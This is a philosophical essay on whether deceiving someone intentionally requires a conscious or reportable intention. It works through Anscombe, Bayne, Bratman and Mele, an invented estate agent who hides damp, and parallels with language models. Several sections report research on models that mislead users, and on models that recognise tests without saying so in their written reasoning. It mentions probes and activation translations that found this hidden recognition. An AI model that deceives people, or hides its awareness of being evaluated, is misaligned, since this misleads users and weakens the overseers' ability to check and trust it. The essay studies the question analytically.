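# Whether Intentional Deception Requires Conscious or Reportable Intent

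## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing another person to have a false belief. This definition leaves open how much the deceiver has to know about her own intention. A person may skilfully and selectively hide a fact from others while giving an innocent explanation that she believes. Similarly, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can mislead a user while the reasoning they write out contains no plan to do so. Whether either case counts as intentional deception depends on whether an intention to deceive must be conscious, or at least something the deceiver could report. The answer matters for blame, legal liability and how developers check their models.

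### Lying and deceiving

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out four conditions in the traditional definition of lying. The speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement need not actually be false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner under interrogation says that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks the man is somewhere else, but the comrade turns out to be there, so the prisoner has lied even though his statement is true. Critics object most to the fourth condition, which requires an intention to deceive. A witness who fears the defendant may give false testimony without hoping that anyone in court will believe it, and a number of philosophers call this a lie told without an intention to deceive.

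On the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. "Deceive" is a success verb, so an attempt counts as deception only if someone ends up with a false belief. Deception doesn't require a statement. In Kant's example, a man packs a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) adds the example of feints in sport. People can also deceive with true statements. For example, when Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week, she answers truthfully that her ex has been ill for a fortnight, but leaves out that she had a date with her ex last night. Some philosophers amend the traditional definition. Thomas Carson thinks the deceiver need not believe that the belief they cause is false, as long as they don't believe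 it is true. Others require that the victim form the belief from evidence the deceiver has arranged, so drugging someone into a false belief would not count.

The word "intentionally" excludes accidents. Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul expects a talk on C. S. Lewis. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan allowed that deception can be unintentional in this way. Many others say that Steffi has only misled Paul. The dispute is partly verbal, because on either usage Steffi and Mary differ in what they were trying to do. The traditional definition does not require the trying to be conscious, though, as Wehofsits (2023) observes in *The relationship between self-deception and other-deception*, most authors take it to be.

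Researchers who study language models began from these definitions but disagree about whether deception requires intention. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a "deliberate attempt" to produce a belief that the model itself considers false. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, drops intention and defines deception by its effects, as signals that systematically produce false beliefs and so lead the receiver to act in the system's favour. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for such behaviour, takes a position between these in *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023). It defines strategic deception as attempting systematically to cause a false belief in another "in order to accomplish some outcome". Apollo chose that phrase over "intentionally" because it considered the two nearly identical in theory and the phrase much clearer to determine in practice. The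 phrase still requires an intention, since philosophers describe doing one thing in order to bring about another as acting with an intention, but it does not imply that the agent is aware of that intention.

The choice of definition affects which cases count as deception. A model may flatter its users only because its training data contained a lot of flattery. Apollo Research would not call that strategic deception without evidence that the flattery serves a goal, but a definition based on effects could include it. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that purely behavioural definitions do not consistently separate deception from error. Errors can also be systematic, as when a model with wrong data about a house misleads every buyer who asks. Telling deception from error requires some view of what the model believes. *Difficulties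 with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that working this out can be much harder for models than for people or animals, because a change of context easily changes what a model appears to believe, and models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

### Dana and the wardrobe

The same difficulty arises with people, as an invented case shows. Dana, an estate agent, has read a survey that found damp in a house she is selling. Before viewings she moves a wardrobe in front of the damp wall, unless the buyers have seen the survey. If someone asks why she moves it, she says that it suits the room, and if someone asks about damp, she says that the house is dry. She is sincere in both answers.

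Dana is not lying, because moving a wardrobe is not a statement and what she says about the damp is false but sincere. Whether she deceives is harder to say. Philosophers disagree about whether merely keeping someone in ignorance is deception, but Dana's buyers normally end up with a false belief as well. After walking round a tidy, furnished room, they leave believing that the walls are sound because of evidence she arranged.

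Only Dana's state of mind remains to be settled. Her explanation does not fit her conduct, since the wardrobe would suit the room equally well when the buyers have read the survey. Something in her keeps track of who knows about the damp, and the question is whether it amounts to an intention to deceive. A second question is whether she knows or believes that the wall is damp, as the traditional definition requires. Her selective use of the wardrobe is evidence that she does, although her sincere answer is evidence against it. The two questions are connected, because a person can hardly act in order to hide damp that she does not, in any sense, believe is there.

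### Intending, foreseeing and acting intentionally

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three things that "intention" covers. A person can have an intention for the future, as when Dana intends on Monday to show the house on Friday but has done nothing about it yet. A person can act with a further intention, as when she telephones a buyer in order to arrange a viewing. And a person can do something intentionally, as when she dials the number on purpose rather than by accident. Philosophers disagree about which of these explains the others. For deception, the further intention matters most. Dana moves the wardrobe intentionally, as she would readily agree. The dispute is over whether she moves it to improve the room, to keep buyers from learning about the damp, or for both reasons.

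Acting in order to bring about a result is also different from merely foreseeing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates this with two bombers. The terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. The tactical bomber aims at a military target and knows that just as many civilians will die. Both foresee the deaths, but only the terror bomber intends them. An estate agent whose house has a single wall long enough for the wardrobe might, in the same way, know that it will cover the damp and put it there because it fits nowhere else. (Criminal law has further grades of fault below purpose, down to negligence.)

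In ordinary usage, "intentionally" has a broader meaning. Suppose a man employed to pump water into a house's cistern discovers that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he poisons the inhabitants intentionally, even though he has no wish to harm them. Joshua Knobe's research suggests that people are more likely to say someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. If "intentionally" has this broader sense in the definition of deception, the agent with one long wall is an intentional deceiver, and a harsh verdict on Dana might reflect disapproval more than any fact about her mind.

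The narrower notion, doing one thing in order to bring about another, is safer here, but it faces what writers on double effect call the problem of closeness. If Dana wants only that buyers not see a stain on a wall, it is unclear whether their false belief about the wall is part of her means or a side effect. There is no agreed general way to draw that line. It may not matter much in Dana's case, since hiding the stain helps the sale only through what the buyers then believe.

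### Conscious, reportable, reported

Discussions of deceptive intent often conflate three requirements: that the intention be conscious, that the agent be able to report it, and that the agent actually report it.

"Conscious" is ambiguous. In *Some Concepts of Consciousness*, the philosopher Block distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there typically is with pain. A representation is access conscious if it is available for free use in reasoning and for the rational control of action, including speech, as the thought that grass is green typically is. A conscious intention may therefore be one that there is something it is like to have, or one that the agent is aware of and can reason with. Block thinks reportability is often the best practical guide to access consciousness but the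 least important element of the concept. Influence on behaviour is not enough for access consciousness. Patients with blindsight, who have damage to the primary visual cortex, say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, but can often guess correctly whether an experimenter has flashed an X or an O there. The information affects their guess, but they cannot freely use it in reasoning.

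An intention to deceive can be conscious, reportable or actually reported without being all three, as four examples from poker show. In the first, a player bets heavily on a weak hand so that the others will think it strong. She knows she is bluffing and could say so but doesn't, so her intention is conscious and reportable but not reported. In the second, a stroke has taken her speech and writing but left her judgement of cards intact. She is as aware of the bluff as before but has no means of reporting it. In the third, a veteran bluffs out of habit while thinking about something else. The intention never crosses his mind, but if asked, he would immediately and truthfully say that he was bluffing. In the fourth, a novice bluffs but would sincerely deny it. A week later, after his coach goes through his bets with him, he tells a friend that he had been trying to scare people out of the game.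 His report is true, but it relies on the coach's evidence, and at the table he was neither aware of the intention nor able to report it.

If the veteran's readiness to answer is all the awareness anyone needs, then "conscious" means the same as "reportable", and consciousness is not a separate requirement.

Intentional deception clearly can't require the deceiver to actually report the intention, since doing so would usually defeat it. Requiring the deceiver to be aware of the intention, or to be able to report it, are both serious candidates. If Dana's answers are as sincere as they seem, she is not aware of any intention to hide the damp and could not truthfully report one if asked. She then has no intention to deceive if either requirement holds, but if neither does, whatever moves her to shift the wardrobe for some buyers and not for others may count as one.

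### What a language model computes and what it writes

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and produces one new token at a time. A single run of the network from its input to the next token is called a forward pass. During the pass, the network computes long lists of numbers called activations. People cannot tell what these numbers represent just by looking at them, but researchers have matched some patterns in them, called features, to concepts such as a particular city or a sentiment.

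*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The researchers found features for Texas active inside the model, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether those features affected the answer, they suppressed them and activated features for California instead, and the model answered "Sacramento". So the model had taken an intermediate step without writing it down. The researchers found such steps using a more readable but imperfect stand-in for the model, and their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The example shows that unwritten steps occur, but not how common they are.

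Many models also write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It consists of ordinary tokens. The model produces each token in a forward pass and adds it to the input for the next one, so the text can help the model reach its answer, but it is not a direct record of the activations. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) finds that leading models can already do some reasoning that leaves no trace in the chain of thought.

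A state is unverbalised when the activations indicate it but neither the written reasoning nor the answer mentions it. Much of the work on such states concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) defines the unverbalised kind causally, as an internal recognition that does not cause the model to acknowledge the test in words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers trained on activations, to distinguish tests from real use. At each model's best layer, the probes scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the models rarely stated the difference. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates activations into sentences. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing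 code, those sentences showed signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time, though Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic warns that the translations can be wrong and sometimes contain details that the original text did not.

"Unverbalised" therefore means only "unreported". A model might leave a fact out of its written reasoning and still state it truthfully when a user asks, as the silent poker player could. To find out, someone has to ask the model and compare its answer with its activations. The omission also doesn't show whether the state is conscious in either of Block's senses. A successful probe shows that some information is present in the network. Showing that the model can use that information freely in reasoning requires separate evidence, and it is harder still to determine whether there is anything it is like to be in the state. A model that misleads a user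 and writes nothing about doing so might therefore be in the silent player's position or in Dana's, and its written reasoning looks the same in both cases.

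## The view that an intention must be conscious or known to the agent

One long-standing view holds that an agent's intentions are always conscious or known to her, which implies that if Dana is sincere, she does not intend to hide the damp. Followers of G. E. M. Anscombe hold that anyone who acts intentionally knows what she is doing. Tim Bayne argues that the mental events that start and guide an action must be conscious. A person can know something without having it in mind, so either claim could be true without the other.

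### Anscombe's "Why?" question

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the agent's reasons. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls the approach "strikingly social" for this reason. Suppose a colleague asks Dana why she is humming. If she answers "I didn't know I was", she refuses the question, and her humming is not intentional. "For no particular reason" does not refuse it, because that answer accepts that she might have had one. An action also has many descriptions, and the agent may know it under some but not others. Dana may know that she is moving a wardrobe but not that she is scratching the floor.

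The agent must also know what she is doing without having to observe it or work it out. Schwenkler (2011), in *Perception and Practical Knowledge*, quotes Anscombe's example of someone who opens a window and happens to throw a spot of light on the wall. If someone asks what she is doing to make that noise, she says at once that she is opening the window. If someone asks about the light, she has to notice it and work out that opening the window caused it. So she opens the window intentionally but lights up the wall unintentionally.

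Anscombe calls the first kind of knowledge practical knowledge and describes it as "the cause of what it understands". She compares a man who shops from a list with a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list does not match what the man bought, the mistake is in the list, but if the shopping list does not match, the mistake is in what he bought.

Anscombe's requirement is closer to reportability than to phenomenal consciousness, because it does not require the agent to have a special feeling. She thought introspection useless for explaining intention, and she argued that when we call an action intentional, we are not referring to an extra feature that accompanies it.

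An obvious difficulty is that people often need their senses to know what they are doing. Someone who means to paint a wall yellow may have picked up the white paint, in which case she is only trying to paint it yellow. Schwenkler replies that practical knowledge can depend on the senses, and that it is distinctive because the agent's awareness of her action helps bring the action about. On this reading, Dana's knowledge that she is hiding the damp can depend on looking at the wall while she positions the wardrobe, but her awareness that she is hiding it must guide what she does.

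### The knowledge thesis and self-deception

Anscombe claims that nobody can do something intentionally without knowing that she is doing it, which Marcus calls the Knowledge Thesis in *Reconciling Practical Knowledge with Self-Deception*. Schwenkler, in a later book on Anscombe quoted by Shepherd and Carter (2022) in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, puts it almost the same way: a person does something intentionally "only if she knows that she is doing this".

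Self-deception looks like a clear counterexample to this view. Marcus imagines a couple, Maya and Gil, who hire a landscaper, Johnny. When Maya and Johnny become friends, Gil lets Johnny go and takes over the garden, working slowly and badly. He gives up when he hears that Johnny now manages the garden centre at a Home Depot, and starts volunteering to run errands there to save Maya the trip. The errands stop when Johnny moves to Miami. Maya accuses Gil of keeping her and Johnny apart. Gil denies it, and Marcus stipulates that he is not lying.

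Three claims now conflict: that intentional action requires knowledge, that Gil is intentionally keeping them apart, and that he does not know he is doing so. Someone could keep the first claim by dropping the second, but Marcus thinks this would be a disaster for Anscombe. Gil gardens in order to keep them apart, so their separation is not a by-product. If means and ends can be related in this way without the agent's knowledge, then knowledge starts to seem unnecessary in ordinary actions too.

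Marcus therefore drops the third claim and argues that Gil does know. For Anscombe, to know what one is doing is to be able to say it without relying on evidence, and people can have abilities that they cannot use at the moment. A juggler who can handle six flaming torches still has that ability while a man in the audience is shooting rubber bands at his face. The rubber bands "mask" the ability, and pain masks Gil's in the same way. To say what he is doing, Gil would have to think about his insecurity and his fear that Maya will leave him, so he keeps the thought out of his mind. He then believes both that he is keeping them apart and that he isn't. Marcus considers this possible as long as Gil never holds the two beliefs in mind together.

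The best evidence for this account is the way Gil adapts. He gardens only while gardening keeps Johnny away, and switches to errands when it no longer would. Marcus argues that to act this way, Gil must take each activity to be a means to his end, and so must already understand himself as pursuing that end. But Marcus admits that he has not considered competing explanations, and that his argument does not distinguish knowledge from mere belief. One serious competing explanation is that some state in Gil could keep track of Johnny and adjust Gil's conduct, producing the same errands, without amounting to knowledge of what he is doing.

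How Gil would come to admit the truth might help decide between these. Marcus points out that people who recover from self-deception often feel that they knew all along. He contrasts them with a hiring committee member whose implicit bias leads him to block female candidates. Evidence of the bias can be a revelation to him, and until then his denials are honest. The poker novice who learned of his bluffing from his coach is more like the committee member than like Gil. This test is weak, though, because a person who has just accepted an embarrassing explanation of his own conduct may easily come to feel that he already knew it.

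Marcus defends the Knowledge Thesis by allowing that people can know things about their own aims that they would sincerely deny. Gil's intention, for example, is not conscious, and he cannot report it while the mask is in place. Anyone who accepts this defence therefore cannot treat a sincere denial as proof that there was no intention.

### Bayne's argument that volition must be conscious

Bayne (2024), in *Against Unconscious Volition*, defends a requirement that Gil would find harder to meet. By a volition he means a representation that starts and guides behaviour, with a content such as "to pour a cup of tea". By "conscious" he means phenomenally conscious. Other philosophers, including Alfred Mele and David Rosenthal, allow that volitions can be unconscious. His argument against them has three premises:

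1. Volition is a personal-level phenomenon, meaning that it belongs to the agent as a whole and not merely to one of her parts.
2. Personal-level phenomena must be able to contribute to "central coordinating agency".
3. Only conscious representations can contribute to it.

It follows that there are no unconscious volitions.

Bayne treats the first premise as self-evident. A person decides to walk along a beach, whereas the computations that steer her between the boulders happen in parts of her. He takes the second premise from Ian Phillips. A state belongs to the agent as such only if it can bear directly on how she coordinates her conduct, which means it must come into rational contact with her judgements, intentions and desires. The other standard way to distinguish an agent's states from those of her parts appeals to consciousness, and using it here would assume the conclusion.

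Bayne illustrates what this excludes with anarchic hand syndrome, which is associated with damage to the medial frontal area and the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain. One of the patient's hands pursues goals that conflict with her own. It may lift a cup of tea to her lips that she knows is too hot to drink, or seize the steering wheel while she is driving, and she may have to hold it down with the other hand. Patients say that the hand "has a mind of its own". Something in the patient represents a goal and guides the hand towards it, yet Bayne denies that this is a volition. The sight of a cup or a wheel triggers the movement, and nothing the patient believes or wants will stop it. He contrasts this with a dieter who reaches for a doughnut. The dieter is also acting against a resolution, but will stop if told that the doughnut is poisoned.

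The example supports the first two premises better than the third. The patient is not aware of the hand's goals from the inside, but those goals are also cut off from the rest of her mind, and either fact might explain why the movements don't seem to be hers. Finding out which fact matters would require a goal that is not conscious but is well integrated with what the agent knows and wants. Dana may have such a goal, since she leaves the wardrobe alone when the buyers have read the survey, and would presumably do the same if a colleague warned her that the floor beneath it was about to give way.

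The argument therefore depends mainly on the third premise, which Bayne supports by analogy with perception. Unconscious perceptions can speed up or slow down a person's thinking, but she can use information in her judgements and plans only if it is consciously accessible to her. Blindsight fits this claim, and Bayne suggests that goals work the same way. This is a reasonable conjecture about human beings, but it is an extrapolation, and Dana and Gil are the kind of case that would count against it.

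His conclusion is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. A volition is an occurrence, like a judgement or an urge, and lasts only while it is affecting thought or behaviour. An intention is a standing state, like a belief, which a person keeps while asleep. Bayne accepts that standing states need not be conscious, and mentions an argument that they never can be. He requires only that an intention produce conscious volitions if it is to change anything. An unconscious intention could therefore still produce a conscious volition to do something innocent.

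Absent-minded actions seem to threaten even the narrow conclusion. People pace around a room, doodle or drum their fingers while thinking about something else. Bayne accepts that these actions are not anarchic, since someone pacing the room would stop on noticing a venomous snake in the corner. But he says the pacer is still aware of what she is doing, at the edge of consciousness and outside her attention. Similarly, he says that experts attend to larger units of action than novices do, and remain aware of the action even when they no longer notice its details. The long-distance lorry driver who "comes to" and can't recall the last stretch of road may have been aware of driving but kept no memory of it.

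These replies are hard to refute, which is partly a weakness. If an agent who reports no awareness may have had it faintly or forgotten it, then almost no report could show that a volition was unconscious. Benjamin Libet's experiments on the timing of decisions raise a separate challenge. Faint background awareness alone also doesn't explain Dana's denials. A man who is pacing will usually agree that he is once someone points it out, but Dana goes on denying that she is hiding anything.

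### Acting without knowing whether one is succeeding

The most influential objection to Anscombe concerns the agent's knowledge rather than consciousness. Donald Davidson imagined a man who presses hard as he writes, trying to make ten legible carbon copies, but cannot tell whether the marks are reaching the bottom sheet. If they are, Davidson thought, he is certainly making ten copies intentionally. Özaltun explains in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens* that the objection assumes knowledge implies belief, so the man does not know that he is succeeding because he does not believe it.

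Defenders of Anscombe usually answer that the copier is too lucky. Shepherd and Carter cite Michael Thompson, who likens him to someone buying a lottery ticket, and Will Small, who likens him to an untrained runner attempting a four-minute mile. In *Knowing Achievements*, Stathopoulos instead replies that the example tacitly relies on the assumption that some intentional actions would require knowledge of a future success, and he sees reasonable grounds for denying that assumption.

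Shepherd and Carter accept that the copier is a poor example and offer a better one, the baseball player Albert Pujols. In 2003 Pujols got a hit in about 36% of his official turns at bat, compared with about 26% for the average major-league player. His hits came from years of practice and fine control, so they are hard to attribute to luck, and most fans would say that he got many of them intentionally. But a batter who fails nearly two times in three does not generally know, as he swings, that he is getting a hit. Many everyday actions are similar, such as cracking an egg without letting any run down the side of the bowl. They argue that intentional action is compatible with a much higher risk of failure than knowledge is.

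Kelley (2024), in *Separating Action and Knowledge*, turns this diagnosis into a general argument. Acting intentionally requires enough control over what one does, while knowing something requires enough warrant for believing it. Control and warrant both come in degrees, different considerations determine how much of each is enough, and nobody has explained why the two thresholds should always coincide.

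One way to defend the thesis is to weaken what the agent has to know. Carlotta Pavese suggests that the agent need only know that she is sufficiently likely to succeed. Shepherd and Carter reply that a pessimistic basketball player can make a shot intentionally even if she thinks her chance is 25% when it is really 50%. Schwenkler concedes that the thesis has exceptions, but still thinks that people who act intentionally typically know what they are doing. Davidson retreated to the weaker requirement that the agent know what she is doing under some description. For example, the copier knows that he is writing, and Pujols knows that he is swinging a bat.

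That fallback is of little use for deception, because every deceiver who is awake knows her action under some description, just as Dana knows that she is moving a wardrobe. A useful requirement would be that the deceiver know what she is trying to achieve. The copier and Pujols both meet it, because they are unsure only whether they are succeeding. Liars are often in the same position, sure of what they are attempting but not of whether anyone believes them. These counterexamples refute the Knowledge Thesis as its defenders state it, but they do not show that a person can have an aim without knowing of it.

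### What non-philosophers say

Vekony, Mele and Rose (2020), in *Intentional action without knowledge*, asked whether non-philosophers accept the thesis. They also tested a more cautious version that requires only awareness of what one is doing, not knowledge. They ran two studies, each with 250 adults in the United States recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Every participant read one of five short stories and rated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), whether the agent knew what he or she was doing, was aware of it, and did it intentionally.

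The first study used skilled actions. In one story, Andy sinks 92% of his free throws. As the ball leaves his hands, lightning cuts the power and thunder drowns out the sound, so he doesn't know the shot went in. The second study used habits. Suzy locks her door every morning, and one day she does it while thinking about something else. She reaches her car, wonders whether she locked the door, and goes back to check.

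| Average rating (4 is the midpoint) | Skilled actions | Habitual actions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did it intentionally | 5.06 | 4.88 |
| The agent knew | 2.38 | 3.32 |
| The agent was aware | 2.20 | 3.05 |

Vekony and colleagues conclude that most people do not think intentional action requires knowledge or awareness, although the paper gives average ratings and not the percentage who agreed. Ratings for "intentionally" were significantly above the midpoint in nine of the ten stories, all except one about mini-golf. Some participants in the second study seem not to have believed that the agent was unaware. Among those who clearly denied that the agent knew or was aware, the average for "intentionally" was lower, at 4.38, but still above the midpoint.

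The authors do not think that majority opinion settles the matter, and other experiments complicate it. Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023), in *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, report that people are less willing to call a success intentional when the agent's belief about how to achieve it is right only by luck. Knowledge of how to do something may therefore matter to ordinary judgement, even if knowledge of success does not.

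The stories also test different things. Andy knows what he is trying to do, so his case makes the same point as the carbon copier's. Suzy's is more informative because she isn't thinking about the door at all. But if a neighbour had stopped her with the key in the lock and asked what she was doing, she would probably have said "locking up", just as the veteran poker player could have said that he was bluffing. Her story therefore suggests that people will call an action intentional even when the agent is not attending to it. It doesn't show what they would say about an agent who sincerely denies her aim when asked.

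### Dana, and systems that may not be conscious

Under Anscombe's original test, Dana moves the wardrobe intentionally but does not hide the damp intentionally, because if a buyer asked why she was hiding it, she would sincerely reply that she wasn't. Under Marcus's version, she could be deceiving her buyers intentionally. She moves the wardrobe only for buyers who haven't read the survey, just as Gil ran errands only while Johnny worked at the shop. If it would pain her to think of herself as cheating people, and if she would one day recognise that she had known what she was doing, then her deception is intentional, and her denials are neither lies nor honest. It would also follow that she believes the wall is damp. But if she could discover her aim only as a stranger would, by studying the pattern of viewings, she would be more like the biased committee member, and Marcus would have no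 grounds for saying that she knew.

Bayne's argument does not settle her case. Her volition to move the wardrobe is conscious, but it could stem from a standing intention to keep buyers from learning about the damp. Bayne would have to rule this out only if the volition had to include that further aim, and he does not argue that it must.

Applying the same argument to a language model raises the question of whether there is anything it is like to be one. If Bayne's third premise holds for every possible agent, then evidence that a model coordinates its conduct centrally would also be evidence that it is conscious. If the premise holds only for minds like ours, the argument doesn't apply to models. Evidence from human perception cannot settle which is true, and Bayne remarks, in setting out the view he opposes, that whether volition can be conscious might vary between cognitive architectures.

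Anscombe's requirement is easier to apply because it concerns what an agent can say rather than what it feels. But a model's own text becomes part of its input, so when it explains an earlier answer it may be reading the transcript, much as Anscombe had to look at the wall to find out about the light. The explanation would express practical knowledge only if the state that guided the misleading answer also produced the explanation. A model could meet this condition even if it had not already written down its aim.

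A model that denied the aim would need something like Marcus's mask to count as intending it. Pain is an unpromising candidate because it raises the question of consciousness again. But Marcus also allows for external masks, such as the rubber bands, and training that penalises a model for mentioning an aim might act as one. To show that the training had acted as a mask, researchers would need to remove its effect and find that the model could then state its aim correctly without seeing a record of its actions.

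## The view that an intention is a state that does the work of a plan

Anscombe and Bayne each treat some knowledge or experience as part of acting on purpose. Michael Bratman's planning theory instead defines an intention by its role in an agent's thinking and conduct. If some state in Dana plays that role, and its aim is to keep buyers from learning about the damp, then she intends to deceive them even though she would sincerely deny it.

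### What an intention does

Bratman set out the theory in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). People have limited time to think and a lot to arrange, so they need to settle some matters early and organise the rest around them. Someone who decides in March to spend a week in Lisbon in May has a partial plan, which she fills in later with flights and a hotel.

Her intention settles the question of whether to go. It resists reconsideration, so she doesn't reopen the matter every morning, though she would if a family member fell seriously ill. It prompts her to work out the means, such as finding a flight. It rules out options that conflict with it, such as a job in Leeds that same week. When May comes, it controls what she does, and she will normally at least try to go.

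These roles come with standards of rationality. Her intentions should be consistent with one another and with her beliefs. If she intends to go and believes that she must renew her passport first, she should intend to renew it or give up the trip.

A belief and a desire together do not function as a plan. Suppose another estate agent, Tom, has read the same survey as Dana. He wants to hide the damp more than he wants anything else this morning, and he believes a wardrobe would hide it, but he is still deciding whether to tell the buyers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman thinks even a person's strongest desire may not be an intention, because it need not commit her to acting. Tom can also rationally want both to hide the damp and to be honest about it, but he can't rationally intend both. Some philosophers still hope to explain intentions as combinations of desires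 and beliefs about means. Any such combination would have to do everything on Bratman's list, so their dispute with him is about what intentions are made of.

Intending something also differs from expecting it. The terror bomber has to work out how to reach the civilians, and he would reject any other operation likely to make them leave the city first. The tactical bomber expects just as many deaths, but he doesn't look for ways to cause them and has no reason to reject an operation that would empty the city.

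### Whether an agent can have the plan without being aware of it

None of these roles is defined in terms of awareness, and engineers can specify them for a machine. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) proposed a design for artificial agents in which existing plans filter out incompatible options, unless an option seems important enough to override the filter. The design does not require the program to be conscious, though a program built this way might not really have intentions.

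Alfred Mele reaches a similar conclusion about people in *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism* (2018). He distinguishes proximal intentions, which are about what to do now, from distal intentions, which are about what to do later. A person who hears a knock may intend to answer the door now and to write a blurb for a friend's book tomorrow. An intention need not begin with a decision. Mele unlocks his office door in the morning without deciding to, because he has no doubt about what to do.

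People keep their distal intentions (to act later) while they sleep, so the harder question is whether a proximal intention (to act now) can be unconscious. According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Mele's *Effective Intentions* (2009), Mele distinguishes having an intention from being conscious of it. He argues that the roles that define intentions do not obviously refer to consciousness, and he can think of "no good argument" that proximal intentions must always be conscious. The reviewer adds that Mele leaves it unclear how far he believes that unconscious intentions exist.

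*On why proximal intentions need to remain snubbed*, a reply to Mele, argues that intentions do more than trigger actions and that other states can also trigger some intentional actions. So when Suzy locks her door while thinking about something else, she may be acting from habit without any proximal intention, conscious or not. This objection is fair for a single habitual act but weaker for conduct that adapts to new obstacles over several days.

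In *Consciousness and its function*, Rosenthal (2008) argues more directly that an intention need not be conscious. He thinks a mental state is conscious only if the person also has a thought that she is in it. A guest's intention to leave a party is one state, and her thought that she intends to leave is another. The intention makes her look for her coat because it is an intention to leave, whether or not she has that thought. In an earlier paper, Rosenthal concluded that being conscious is never essential to a mental state, since the same state can be conscious on one occasion and unconscious on another. Bayne replies that the most scientifically informed theories of this kind concern processes in parts of a person rather than her thoughts, so they do not lead directly to the conclusion that there are unconscious volitions.

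Rosenthal also holds that a state is conscious if and only if the person can report it, unless something independent blocks the report. A state that the person knows about only by consciously inferring it from their own behaviour does not count as conscious. The poker novice who learned of his bluffing from his coach would therefore have been bluffing unconsciously. If Rosenthal is right, rejecting the requirement that an intention be conscious also means rejecting the requirement that it be reportable.

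Rosenthal's experimental evidence is weaker than his argument. In Libet's studies, people flexed a wrist whenever they liked and then said when they had first been aware of the urge or decision to do it. On average, brain activity began to build up about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but their reported awareness came only about 200 milliseconds before it. Rosenthal identifies the early activity with a volition that is not yet conscious. Mele sees no good reason to place the intention that early. He also warns against generalising from people choosing an arbitrary moment to flex a wrist to people deciding, say, whether to lie to get out of trouble. Even if Rosenthal is right, the volition stays unconscious for only about a third of a second, whereas Dana's would have to stay unconscious through a week of viewings.

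### A week of viewings

Suppose Dana shows the house every day from Monday to Friday and sincerely explains each thing she does by how the room looks.

On Monday Dana moves the wardrobe in front of the damp wall. This alone shows little, because a habit of covering bare walls would have the same result. On Tuesday the owners take the wardrobe away, and she borrows a tall bookcase and puts it in the same place. She has found a new means to some end, and the two pieces of furniture share the feature that they cover the stain. On Wednesday a colleague suggests clearing the room to make it look larger. Dana usually gives other sellers this advice, but she turns it down, so something has ruled out an option she would normally favour. On Thursday a buyer wanders towards the bookcase, and she calls him over to look at the garden. She is monitoring events and correcting them as she acts. She does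 not reconsider during the week whether to keep the wall covered.

So far, an intention to hide an ugly stain would explain everything Dana has done. On Friday, after the buyers have read the survey, Dana leaves the bookcase in the hall. The stain is as ugly as it was on Thursday, so the change is explained by an aim about what the buyers believe, not by one about only the room's appearance.

Dana intends to deceive the buyers only if some state in her guides her conduct and has their false belief as its goal, or as a step towards a goal such as selling the house. If that state is a plan for the week, it must also settle whether she will deceive them and keep that settled. Finding new means to the goal and rejecting options that conflict with it are strong evidence of such a plan, but a short deception may give her no occasion to do either. Someone who blurts out "no, it's dry" in answer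 to a buyer's sudden question may be lying on purpose without having planned anything.

Velleman uses spontaneous actions of this kind to ask why acting intentionally should require an intention at all, if intentions are plans. Bratman's theory can accommodate such actions, because he allows that a person can act "with the intention" of achieving something merely because a desire guides her towards it. For example, a swindler with one car to sell may send two buyers the same false service history. He knows that he can't sell the car to both, so he can't rationally plan to cheat each of them into buying it. Bratman would say that he endeavours to cheat each of them. Hugh McCann objects that this multiplies states that resemble intentions. The dispute makes little difference to the definition of deception, because the swindler aims to cause a false belief with both messages.

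### Whether an intention includes a belief about what one will do

The main rival to Bratman's account holds that an intention is, or at least involves, a belief about what one will do. People often express intentions as though they were beliefs, as in "I am going to sell the house", and Paul Grice pointed out that "I intend to do it, but I might not" sounds peculiar. Velleman adds an argument from planning, which Alonso (2020) examines at length in *Planning on a Prior Intention*. Velleman asks why anyone should make plans that assume he will be in Chicago on Saturday if he has no view on whether he will be there. On this account, Dana intends to keep buyers from learning about the damp only if she believes that she will do so, which means that her intention again requires a form of self-knowledge.

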